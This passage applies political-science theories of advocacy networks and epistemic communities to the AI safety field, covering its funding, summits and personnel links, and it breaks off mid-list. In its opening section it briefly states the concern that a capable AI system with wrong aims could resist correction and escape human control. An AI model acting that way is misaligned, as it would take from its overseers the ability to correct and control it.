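# Transnational advocacy networks and the cross-border spread of AI safety

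## AI safety and the theory of transnational advocacy networks

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it and human extinction. Its participants are researchers, company staff, officials, donors and campaigners, many of whom know one another across national borders. They roughly fit what political scientists call a transnational advocacy network, in which actors in several countries work on the same issue, share the same values and regularly exchange information and help. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink developed the theory in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) to explain how activists influence governments far stronger than themselves.

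No published study appears to have fully applied Keck and Sikkink's theory to AI safety. Scholars have tended to treat the field as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whose knowledge influences governments that are unsure what to do. Any match between the theory's categories and the AI safety record is therefore a contestable inference.

The central fear in AI safety is that people could lose control of AI systems. Companies are building systems that may outperform people at most tasks, and advocates doubt that anyone knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the aims its makers intended. A system with the wrong aims and enough ability could resist correction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also describes the major companies as locked in a race. It warns that malicious groups could use the resulting systems for cyberattacks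 or new biochemical weapons, and that very few people could end up holding power.

Advocates agree less about remedies. Many want independent testers to examine frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) before release, and developers to hold back any model that fails. Some would go further and halt the training of more powerful systems. Most advocates look beyond their own governments because a runaway system would not stay within the country that built it, and one country's caution achieves little if a rival continues development.

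### A small field and a crowded summit calendar

In the early 2010s very few people worked on AI safety for a living. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that two organisations did almost all the work in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, to perhaps $6.6 million, by which time more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. Even so, the largest technical group had only seven research fellows at the end of 2016. The totals cover only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. They slightly overstate the growth, since several researchers had moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where the same person costs far more.

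Head counts are less certain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* originally estimated that the field had about 50 full-time staff in 2015. A reader who had been around at the time replied that he would have guessed 30 at most, and the analyst conceded that the model's figure was too high, since it assumes every organisation started at its present size. "A few dozen" seems a fair estimate. The same analysis gives about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical matters. These are one person's guesses from staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, though even a twofold error would hardly change the overall picture. Another reader compared the 1,100 with the 690,900 full-time jobs that Britain's statistics office counted in the country's green economy in 2023.

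Yet governments have been meeting on the subject since 2023. The first four dates below come from *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, and the last comes from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom: 1–2 November 2023
- Seoul, South Korea: 21–22 May 2024
- Paris, France: 10–11 February 2025
- New Delhi, India: February 2026
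- Geneva, Switzerland: planned for 21–22 June 2027

Governments have already announced hosts through 2028, according to Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

The popularity of ChatGPT explains why governments paid attention to AI. After its release in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people tried it or its rivals, and ministers would have had to take an interest whatever a few hundred specialists thought. But its popularity does not explain why the first summit had "safety" in its title and dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, when unemployment, bias, copyright and surveillance all had larger and older constituencies. A small group had already developed that interpretation and presented it to the relevant officials. Keck and Sikkink asked how small groups do this for other causes.

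### What counts as a network

Their book covers human rights in Latin America, the destruction of tropical forests and violence against women, with a chapter on forerunners such as the Anglo-American campaign against slavery. In each case, people with no army, little money and no vote in the country concerned had some effect on how a state behaved. Keck and Sikkink define a transnational advocacy network as the relevant actors working internationally on an issue who are bound together by "shared values, a common discourse, and dense exchanges of information and services."

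The definition excludes groups that deplore the same thing but never communicate with each other. It also excludes a multinational company and its suppliers, which constantly exchange information but have no common cause. "Discourse" means that members describe the problem in the same terms, so that allies in one country can understand a report from another. "Services" covers training, staff time and money. Keck and Sikkink also point to people moving between jobs within a network, which spreads skills, habits and contacts.

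They list seven kinds of actor that may belong:

1. international and domestic nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) that do research and advocacy;
2. local social movements;
3. foundations;
4. the media;
5. churches, trade unions, consumer organisations and intellectuals;
6. parts of regional and international intergovernmental organisations;
7. parts of the executive or parliamentary branches of governments.

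Few networks contain all seven. NGOs are in every network that Keck and Sikkink studied, and they usually start the campaign and press stronger actors to take a position. The words "parts of" in the last two entries allow a sympathetic official to be a member while the rest of the official's own government remains the target, meaning the body whose conduct the campaign wants to change. This happens often, and a theory that treated states as single actors could not describe it.

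Keck and Sikkink's list does not include companies, so it fits AI safety awkwardly. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical safety team in the world by the end of 2016, with three to four full-time researchers. People who shared the cause thus worked for companies whose conduct advocates wanted to change. The seventh entry, which covers parts of governments, could be stretched to include parts of companies. Keck and Sikkink did not do this, and the analogy is weaker than it sounds because a company has a direct financial interest in how people describe its product.

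Keck and Sikkink chose "network" because they wanted a word for loose ties that are voluntary, run in both directions and cross the line between officials and outsiders. "Movement" suggests large numbers of people in the streets, which many of these campaigns never had, and "coalition" suggests an alliance with agreed tactics and perhaps an end date. Keck and Sikkink also wanted to convey that these ties are structures that shape what members do and that members reshape in turn. It helped that activists already used the word for themselves. The drawback is that "network" sounds egalitarian, while real networks have rich and poor members, and the rich ones often choose the agenda. Later scholars pressed this point harder than Keck and Sikkink did.

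### Money, knowledge and principle

Keck and Sikkink distinguish advocacy networks from other transnational networks by what chiefly motivates their members. Banks and multinational companies have instrumental goals, such as profit. Scientific groups and epistemic communities share causal ideas, meaning beliefs about cause and effect. Advocacy networks share principled ideas, meaning beliefs about what is right or wrong. Each type of network also has a characteristic resource. Companies rely on economic power, and experts rely on technical knowledge that officials cannot easily check. Advocates have to rely on well-chosen, well-timed information and the moral force of what it reveals.

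AI safety does not fit neatly into this scheme. Most advocates hold both a causal belief, that a sufficiently capable system trained by present methods may escape human control, and a principled belief, that no company may risk everyone's life without asking. People argue over the causal belief with experiments and mathematics, but no experiment bears on the principle. If the causal belief were false, the principle would give advocates little to do, whereas campaigners against torture did not first have to establish that torture causes suffering.

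The classification depends on the word "primarily", and the early field looks more like a body of experts than a campaign. In 2014 its two institutes did research, the one at Oxford on long-range strategy and the one at Berkeley on a narrow mathematical agenda. As late as February 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* found little focused outreach, largely because organisations were cautious for fear of framing the issue badly. One would not expect such caution from activists. However, the count of people in the field included only those who had set out to reduce a particular danger, and that shared mission is a value as much as a hypothesis.

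### When networks form, and what they do

Keck and Sikkink expect transnational advocacy networks to emerge under three conditions, and they reject the idea that injustice or cheaper air fares and telephone calls are enough to produce them. First, domestic groups cannot reach their own government, or reach it and get nowhere, so they look for allies abroad who can press it from outside. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. Second, there must be "political entrepreneurs", activists who believe that networking will serve their cause and who work to build the network. Third, people need places to meet. Conferences and other international contacts create trust between strangers, which matters when one side must act on facts that it cannot check for itself.

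AI safety clearly had entrepreneurs and conferences. A blockage between advocates and their governments is harder to find, since the early advocates lived mostly in Britain and the United States, where they were free to write to their representatives.

Once a network exists, it has four main tactics:

- **Information politics:** producing credible, usable information quickly and moving it to where it will have most effect.
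- **Symbolic politics:** using events, symbols and stories to make a distant problem mean something to people far away.
- **Leverage politics:** getting powerful actors to press a target that the network cannot move itself.
- **Accountability politics:** holding powerful actors to what they have already promised.

The book separately measures how far a campaign gets with these, in five stages that run from getting an issue discussed to changing what states do.

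### The Argentine campaign

The human rights campaign against Argentina's military government shows how the parts of the theory work together. The armed forces took power in March 1976 and began to secretly abduct, torture and kill suspected opponents, while denying that they were holding them. Relatives went to police stations, barracks and courts and learned nothing. This was a clear case of blockage, because the state responsible for hearing their complaints was committing the crimes.

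According to Keck and Sikkink, Amnesty International, the London-based human rights organisation, and groups of Argentine exiles first drew the world's attention to the junta's abuses. Amnesty sent a mission to Argentina in November 1976 and published its findings the next year. Until then, foreign governments had relied mostly on rumours and the junta's denials. In April 1977, mothers of the missing began to gather in the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace, and newspaper readers abroad soon came to recognise the story by the women's white headscarves. Dutch churches and the Norwegian parliament gave grants to keep the Mothers going, and the Ford Foundation, an American charity, supported a legal centre in Buenos Aires that documented cases.

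None of these people could threaten a military government, but the United States could. The Carter administration reduced planned military aid to Argentina in 1977 because of the abuses, and Congress then ended military assistance from 30 September 1978. Washington also held up finance from the Export-Import Bank, a government lender that supports American exporters, for equipment that Argentina wanted for a hydroelectric project. The junta had been dismissing foreign criticism as interference in its internal affairs, but in 1978 it agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an organ of the Organization of American States, and the United States released the money. The commission arrived in September 1979 and published a damning report in 1980. Argentina was a member of the organisation and had signed up to its principles, so it could not easily dismiss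 the commission's work as foreign interference.

Disappearances in Argentina fell steeply after 1978, but the dates alone cannot show that international pressure caused the fall, because by then the army had destroyed the guerrilla groups and killed a large share of the people it was hunting. Keck and Sikkink compare Argentina with Mexico, where troops fired on a student demonstration in Mexico City in October 1968. No substantial human rights network existed at that time, and foreign governments hardly reacted. The contrast is good evidence that it takes a network to turn an atrocity into an international issue, but weaker evidence that international attention then stops the killing, because the two countries differed in so many other ways.

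The type of harm is probably the largest obstacle to applying the transnational advocacy network model to AI. The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo had the victims' names and photographs and could identify the government responsible. AI safety advocates warn mainly of harm that has not happened, to victims nobody can yet identify, through a chain of events that experts dispute. Their information politics therefore has to rely on forecasts, test results and the speaker's reputation.

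### What later scholars changed

The blockage condition was the first part of the theory to be relaxed. In *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, Sikkink (2005), who had co-written the book, noted that many labour and environmental activists go abroad for the opposite reason to the Argentines. Their own legislatures had listened to them, and they feared that trade bodies would undo what they had won. She therefore sorted cases by how open domestic and international institutions are to activists.

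| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Activism has little chance | Boomerang pattern |
| **Domestic institutions open** | Defensive campaigns to protect gains made at home | Insider/outsider coalition |

In the last of these cases, activists work mostly through their own political system and use international bodies as a supplement. Openness in Sikkink's sense also varies by issue within one country. A democracy that gives an independent central bank control of interest rates has closed that issue to ordinary pressure, whatever its elections are like. What matters is how activists perceive and compare the openings. AI safety activists can therefore be blocked even in London or Washington. A government may listen to everyone and still have no say over which AI systems a private company trains, in which case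 the company, rather than the government, is closed to activists.

Scholars have also been revising the theory's account of the direction in which advocacy travels. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes the original theory as a local-international-local circuit and uses "transcalar" for advocacy that moves among levels without having to follow that route. Activists in the global South have meanwhile gained two decades of experience with foreign partners, so the picture of a helpless local group calling for rescue looks dated.

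*Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025), a forum of nine scholars, is the fullest recent review of the subject. It adds actors to the 1998 list. Private law firms, which have well-connected lawyers and growing revenues, now do human rights work for free. They escape the restrictions that many states place on ordinary campaigners, such as the limits that some 130 countries set on NGOs' access to foreign money. More than twenty permanent digital campaign organisations, such as MoveOn in the United States and GetUp in Australia, sign up members online for free, test messages on them and drop the ones that get little response. They mostly have their members put pressure on national politicians rather than international organisations. Critics call this "clicktivism" and say it takes little effort and gives decision-makers nothing to fear.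 Defenders answer that it lets a movement grow very fast and can contribute to street protest and lobbying.

Older organisations have also changed. Hall and colleagues report that as NGOs become more professional, they spend more staff time on administration and tend to soften their demands. This is a plausible risk for any cause that depends on a few large donors and wants to keep its access to ministries, and AI safety seems to do both.

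Scholars of transnational advocacy networks once studied liberal causes almost exclusively, though conservative groups have built networks of the same form. CitizenGo, which campaigns against what it calls gender ideology, copied the methods of progressive digital organisations. It claims 18 million members, works in more than a dozen languages, and spent $32.7 million on such campaigns in Europe between 2008 and 2018. Keck and Sikkink's definition does not exclude it, since others need not approve of a network's "shared values". An advocacy network is thus a form of organisation, and showing that AI safety has this form would not show whether its warnings are correct.

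The finding most relevant to AI safety is that human rights advocates at the United Nations have been turning away from diplomats and toward the committees of independent experts who interpret treaties. They need few public campaigns for this, because they work through informal coalitions with the experts, whom they often knew as colleagues before the experts joined the committees. Hall and colleagues add that this influence is hard to study because it happens in private conversations. It also blurs the distinction between principled and causal networks on which the 1998 typology rests. An advocate who helps an expert colleague draft the authoritative reading of a treaty is both campaigning and supplying expertise, and a government may be unable to tell which of the two persuaded it.

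## Epistemic communities: the rival explanation

Keck and Sikkink begin with activists who know what they want but cannot get it from a government, while the main rival account begins with officials who ask experts about a problem they do not understand. Haas (1992) set out this account in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, written for a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cite the essay. She found that few scholars check whether the experts have the traits Haas required, and that many use the term loosely for any group that gives policy advice. People who call AI safety an epistemic community may be using the term in this loose sense.

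Haas objected to theories of international politics that assume governments know their own interests. The assumption works well enough for borders and tariffs, but badly for questions such as whether industrial gases are damaging the ozone layer. A minister who cannot answer that question does not know whether the country would gain or lose from banning the gases.

### What members share

An epistemic community, as Haas defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common:

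1. principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, which they draw from studying the problem and use to judge what a given policy would do;
3. notions of validity, meaning standards internal to the group for deciding what counts as knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the same problems, presumably because members think people will be better off as a result.

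The scientists who worried about the ozone layer fit the list easily. They thought people deserved protection from extra ultraviolet radiation, believed chlorofluorocarbons (gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans) were destroying ozone, accepted atmospheric measurements and models as evidence, and wanted governments to restrict the gases.

Both these experts and Keck and Sikkink's advocates have values, but they differ in where their policy comes from. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, says that an epistemic community's goals must derive from its expert knowledge, and that the community loses authority with officials if its goals come from anywhere else. The experts do not have to be right. Haas is interested in their influence, and he treats knowledge as belief that the relevant group has accepted, which later work may overturn.

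### From uncertainty to institutions

The process starts with uncertainty. A government may be unsure because its success depends on other governments' choices, or because nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Officials do not always notice how little they know, and often seek help only after a crisis or a failed policy. Experts can also create the shock by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers. Haas thinks uncertainty matters politically as well as intellectually. Leaders normally judge a proposal by who supports it, and ministries normally handle a new problem with their existing procedures. If a problem is strange enough, neither habit helps much, and expert advice carries more weight.

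Officials then turn to specialists. Some want to understand the problem, while others want backing for a policy they have already chosen, an excuse to wait, or somebody to blame if things go wrong. Scholars of organisations expect leaders to follow credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect them to accept only advice that serves their existing ends. Haas draws on both groups and adds that specialists whom a government calls in as cover sometimes take policy well beyond what it intended.

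The specialists interpret the problem by describing how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from each course of action. Sometimes they tell a government directly what its interests are, and sometimes they point out the important features and let officials draw the conclusion. A government that learns that foreign factories are raising its citizens' risk of skin cancer discovers an interest in a treaty, even though its power and its voters have not changed. Specialists also explain why some options would not work, which leaves politicians with fewer to choose from.

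Finally, the ideas become established in institutions. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees and the secretariats of international organisations, and the officials they have persuaded in turn persuade their counterparts abroad. Cooperation based on the experts' view can then continue even after the states that first pushed for it lose the power to enforce it.

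Haas accepts that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve. He also draws a lesson from a study of the economists who planned the postwar monetary order, which is that experts could agree only on matters well away from political struggle. Expert agreement can even end cooperation. Research on international commodity agreements, which were meant to help producers of raw materials, led to a consensus that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

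The direction of influence is also easy to mistake. Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed on their own among researchers from those that governments assembled to justify a decision they had already made. One of her examples is the committee under Jacques Delors that planned Europe's single currency, whose experts worked out how to reach a goal that political leaders had set. The presence of experts near a decision is therefore weak evidence that they influenced it. Haas recommends tracing what members believed and whom they advised, then comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not, and the same country before and after they arrived. Few people who use his term have done this slow work.

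### Experts, campaigners and officials

A two-part diagram in Haas's essay separates epistemic communities from the groups that people confuse them with. One half sorts groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether they share principled beliefs. The other sorts them by whether they have an agreed knowledge base and whether they have common interests. Put together, the two halves give this:

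- Epistemic communities share both kinds of belief, and they pursue common interests from an agreed base of knowledge.
- Interest groups and social movements share principled beliefs and common interests, but their members need not agree on causes, and their knowledge base is disputed or absent.
- Disciplines and professions share causal beliefs and an agreed knowledge base, but no principled beliefs and no common interest in a policy.
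- Legislators and bureaucratic agencies share none of these things. Coalitions of bureaucrats differ from them only in having common interests.

Economists form a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but disagree about what governments should do. Keynesians, a subgroup of economists with a definite programme, could form an epistemic community. A campaign against a dam, by contrast, can unite people who expect the dam to flood their village with people who regard the river as sacred, even if they never settle their differences.

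Most AI safety advocates would fall among the experts in the first half of the diagram, because they combine causal and principled beliefs. They fit that category less easily in the second half, because AI researchers dispute how likely a loss of control is.

### The withdrawal test

Haas proposes distinguishing experts from campaigners by how they respond to anomalies that undermine their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, but an interest group would not. Dunlop quotes an earlier version from 1990, in which experts who meet anomalous data "would retract their advice or suspend judgement." She explains that the community's standing as an adviser depends on its causal beliefs and standards of validity, so it has nothing to offer once these fail.

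His example is whaling, taken from Peterson's *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992). The International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental regulator, adopted stricter management procedures in 1974 and a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Three groups outside government influenced what states wanted from it: whaling industry managers, who had an economic interest; cetologists, who study whales; and environmentalists, who lobbied for a cause. If new surveys had shown far more whales than anyone expected, a cetologist who had advised a low catch because whales were scarce would have had to withdraw that advice. An environmentalist who thought killing whales was wrong would have had no reason to change position, and a manager would have welcomed the news and asked for a bigger quota.

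The example illustrates the test, but Haas does not report that any cetologist ever withdrew. The commission's later history suggests that experts can also be sidelined. According to *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), better scientific advice was one important reason the commission became more conservation-minded, but policy then turned into "a battle over values" in which members paid little attention to the more sophisticated advice. The chapter is unsympathetic to the environmentalists, whom it accuses of hijacking the commission. Still, an observer who saw only that scientists had become less prominent could easily conclude that they had passed the withdrawal test, when members had stopped listening to them.

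Members also judge anomalies by their own standards, so the community decides for itself whether its beliefs have failed. Haas allows members to debate new findings intensely and then revise their consensus, but he gives no rule for telling a healthy revision from a refusal to admit error. Most awkwardly, he argues elsewhere in the same essay that members' ties to one another give them moral support and inhibit them from recanting shared beliefs. This describes close-knit groups well, but it is also a reason to doubt that an epistemic community would withdraw when the evidence contradicted its beliefs.

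His evidence that experts are independent shows them standing up to an employer, whereas the withdrawal test is whether they would give up a conclusion of their own. Atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept to their scientific beliefs when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs, and the US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion, resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. A fair test would require members to say beforehand which finding would change their advice.

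### How arms control reached Moscow

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), a study of nuclear arms control, is the most useful of the original cases for thinking about AI, because the experts it describes also had to advise on a catastrophe that nobody had observed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety advocates, recommends the article partly because its scientists and strategists resemble the site's own community.

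The community Adler describes was American and came from several professions. Economists such as Thomas Schelling brought game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best move depends on the other's. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. Physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories became government advisers, some of them on the President's Science Advisory Committee.

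Their central idea was that nuclear rivals could make each other safer without disarming or becoming friends. If each side can retaliate after any attack, neither has a reason to strike first. A missile defence system, though it looks purely defensive, weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, which may tempt its owner to attack and gives the opponent a reason to build more missiles. They concluded that both sides should limit their defences, an idea that generals and voters were unlikely to reach on their own.

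At least one member accepted a technical finding before he adopted the policy. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, had been staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how to defend the United States against nuclear attack. He recalled that its conclusions convinced him that protecting the population in a global nuclear war was not feasible. He then took up arms control. This is his own account, written after he had taken a side, but it describes the order of events that Haas's theory requires.

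The arms controllers next had to persuade a government. They were competing with strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and with campaigners for complete disarmament. In Adler's account, the American government chose the arms controllers' ideas as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders came to accept much of the reasoning, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. A powerful state thus spread its own experts' ideas abroad, without any group blocked by its government having to look for foreign allies.

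Adler adds that the community was a collection of factions with common ground against various rivals, so an epistemic community may need less agreement than the list of four traits implies. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American peace group with a very different vision, sometimes helped the cause of arms control, and scientists who would have preferred disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Someone studying only the peace movement could probably have described much of this as a campaign.

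One may also doubt how much the experts really knew. Cross reports that Adler himself called their knowledge in a sense imaginary, since nobody could test it by experiment. Policy makers treated the theory of deterrence as proven, and by acting on it they helped to make it true. Other scholars would explain the treaty without the experts. The political scientist Steve Weber, whom Adler discusses, traced the change in superpower relations to the two powers' position as joint custodians of weapons that set them apart from all other states. That position could explain why both sides wanted some agreement, but it is less clear why it would have led them to restrict defences in particular. The experts' theory does seem necessary to explain that choice.

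Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, conclude from the whole set of studies that expert influence persists mainly through the institutions that experts help to create. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly supports this. It lasted thirty years, until an American government that wanted missile defences withdrew in 2002.

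### Generals, diplomats and priests

Twenty years after the special issue, Cross complained that scholars had narrowed the concept to scientists and treated each community as simply present or absent. She proposed that communities vary in strength, and that more cohesive ones are likely to have more influence. She measures cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, and whether they share professional norms and a common culture. A community need not score highly on all four.

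She also ties the influence of epistemic communities less closely to crises. She argues that uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics, so experts are always at work, and a group usually needs to have built its reputation before a crisis to be heard during one. This fits AI safety better than a model that depends on a shock, since the field had organisations and a research programme years before ChatGPT.

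Members of an epistemic community need not be scientists. Haas said so in 1992, but Cross goes much further, including groups of senior military officers, ambassadors and religious leaders. The three-star generals and admirals on the European Union's Military Committee told her that they easily reach consensus on their advice because their training and careers are so alike. When a national government sends firm instructions that would break a consensus, a senior officer will sometimes stay away from the meeting and have a deputy read them out.

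This anecdote shows that cohesion is real, and also why it is a doubtful guide to knowledge. Colleagues who avoid contradicting each other will agree in public whether or not the evidence supports them, and an official outside the group cannot tell the difference. Cross sees it as a strength that social cohesion can help members overcome substantive disagreements, and it surely does strengthen their influence. But Haas wanted consensus to come from shared tests of validity, not from friendship. In a small field like AI safety, where many members know one another, it is particularly easy to confuse the two.

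The revision blurs the line between epistemic communities and advocacy networks. Keck and Sikkink found the same frequent meetings, trust, sense of purpose and common culture among activists. Cross still says that a gathering of "Free Tibet" activists is probably not an epistemic community, because they are driven by a moral imperative rather than professional expertise. Yet she accepts another scholar's argument that Protestant leaders who opposed apartheid in South Africa formed one, based on their rigorous training in interpreting scripture and norms such as equality and respect for life. A moral imperative almost certainly drove them too. In practice, the two groups differ because clergy have credentials and a recognised profession, and Keck and Sikkink list churches among the members of advocacy networks.

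Cross suggests identifying motives through interviews, founding documents and public statements. These are worth reading, but campaigners who want access to a ministry have good reason to sound like experts. Experts also have to campaign, since, according to the negotiation scholar James Sebenius, whose argument Dunlop reports, an epistemic community must bargain with other groups to turn its natural supporters into a winning coalition. Because motives are hard to establish and tactics overlap, how a group behaves under strain is probably better evidence.

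### What each account predicts

Disagreement among experts is one problem for the epistemic-community explanation. Haas observes that when specialists split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Dunlop found something similar in her studies of growth hormones for cattle and a hormone that raises milk yields. Experts in the European Union and the United States read the same evidence in opposite ways, and the governments used their readings to justify opposite policies. A split among experts hurts an advocacy network less, because the network can cite the specialists who agree with it and its principle does not depend on a consensus.

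The table compares the two accounts. Haas wrote before Keck and Sikkink and compared his experts with interest groups, so the entries on how advocates handle evidence and expert disagreement extend his remarks about interest groups to advocates. He does not discuss what experts do once a government stops asking for advice, so that entry is an inference from his mechanism.

| | Advocacy network | Epistemic community |
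|---|---|---|
| **Source of access** | Sympathetic insiders, publicity and allies abroad, often after a refusal at home | Requests from officials who are unsure what to do, then posts in ministries and advisory bodies |
| **Main resource** | Well-timed information and its moral force | Recognised expertise with a consensus behind it |
| **Response to contrary evidence** | Corrects the claim and continues the campaign, because the principle still stands | Suspends or retracts the advice |
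| **Response to expert disagreement** | Cites the experts who agree and carries on | Argues internally until a new consensus forms, and loses influence in the meantime |
| **Conduct when a government turns hostile** | Seeks stronger allies to press it and publicises its broken promises | Continues the research, relies on institutions it has already shaped and advises governments that still ask |
| **Kind of outcome** | A target changes its words or conduct under pressure | Officials come to see their own interests differently and build rules on that view |

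## How people, money and organisations linked the countries

In both accounts, members must be in regular contact. Keck and Sikkink require "dense exchanges of information and services", while Haas expects experts to persuade their counterparts abroad and take posts in government. Evidence of contact therefore cannot show which account fits better, but it can show whether AI safety had a network at all and who was at its centre.

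Researchers define the density of a network as the share of possible links that actually exist. Among n groups there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. If L of those pairs have a link, then:

density = 2L/(n(n−1))

The answer is 0 when no two groups are in contact and 1 when every group is in contact with every other.

An invented example has five groups: a funder in San Francisco, an institute in Oxford, a think tank in Washington, and campaigns in Brussels and Paris. They make ten possible pairs. If the funder gives money to the other four, which never speak to each other, four of the ten pairs are linked and the density is 0.4. The density is also 0.4 if the funder supports only Oxford, Oxford trains people for Washington, Washington sends its research to Brussels, and Brussels lends staff to Paris. But if the funder withdrew, the first network would have no links left, while the second would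 keep three of the six possible links among the remaining four groups, a density of 0.5.

Keck and Sikkink think dense networks campaign better, but warn that density is hard to measure and that the number of members is only part of it. They also consider whether members can get and spread information, whether the target finds them credible, and whether they can speak for people outside the network. By that standard, one adviser whom a prime minister trusts could matter more than dozens of groups that exchange newsletters.

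### From Oxford and California to Whitehall

People in Oxford and California began by exchanging ideas. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter by Campos and Schiff, describes more than a decade of mailing-list conversation between the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley charity that feared advanced AI. The charity's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to its main donor, Peter Thiel, who became the first investor in DeepMind, their London company, which aimed to build advanced AI. Siméon Campos runs an AI safety nonprofit in Paris, so the chapter is more reliable on who knew whom than on how successful they were.

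The next generation moved between companies and nonprofits. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both left after 2020, Amodei to found Anthropic, a competing company, and Christiano to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. The center later started a group that tests companies' models.

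The British government drew on these circles in 2023, when it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to study the risks of the most capable models. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had urged ministers to have the Taskforce report directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. That November, the Taskforce became the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

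| Person | Before the Taskforce | Role in 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yoshua Bengio** | Founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal | Advisory board | Chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| **Paul Christiano** | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | Advisory board | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| **Matt Clifford** | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, a London investor in start-ups | Vice-chair of the board and Sunak's joint representative for the Bletchley summit | Anthropic executive |
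| **David Krueger** | Student of Bengio's, then a lecturer at Cambridge | Researcher | Founder of Evitable, an advocacy group |
| **Jade Leung** | Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, then OpenAI | Staff | Chief technology officer of the British institute |

Much of the public record of these ties comes from The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit that investigated the Taskforce in October 2023. Its report also covers what Keck and Sikkink would call services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, and the Alignment Research Center was one of its technical partners. The government had no frontier models and few people able to test one, but within months it had access to both models and testers.

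Some people influenced governments without holding an official post. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence and spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, according to the New Statesman (2026). In a density score, a link like this counts the same as any other.

People have since moved the other way, from government to companies. In September 2026 Clifford became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, responsible for its work with governments outside North America (The Stack). He had planned to keep chairing ARIA, the British public agency that funds high-risk research, and Anthropic said he would stay out of any matter in which the two jobs conflicted (Figueiredo, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, still saw a clear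 conflict of interest, and Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling pointed out that Anthropic had already recruited Sunak. He wants a statutory waiting period before policymakers can join companies affected by their policies.

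A month earlier, Anthropic had made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI and sat on the trust that Anthropic created to help oversee the company.

### Grants and fellowships

The first large sum came from the Californian businessman Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a charity near Boston. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-creator of Skype, was one of the institute's founders and had been an early investor in DeepMind, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. The institute used much of Musk's gift to support 37 research teams. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for an AI policy centre that two English universities, Oxford and Cambridge, were to run together.

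Open Philanthropy soon overtook every other donor. It mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has called itself Coefficient Giving since 2025. Campos and Schiff put its AI risk grants at $330 million in total by 2023. Politico, an American news organisation, listed several of the larger ones in its October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*:

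- $30 million to OpenAI, in 2017
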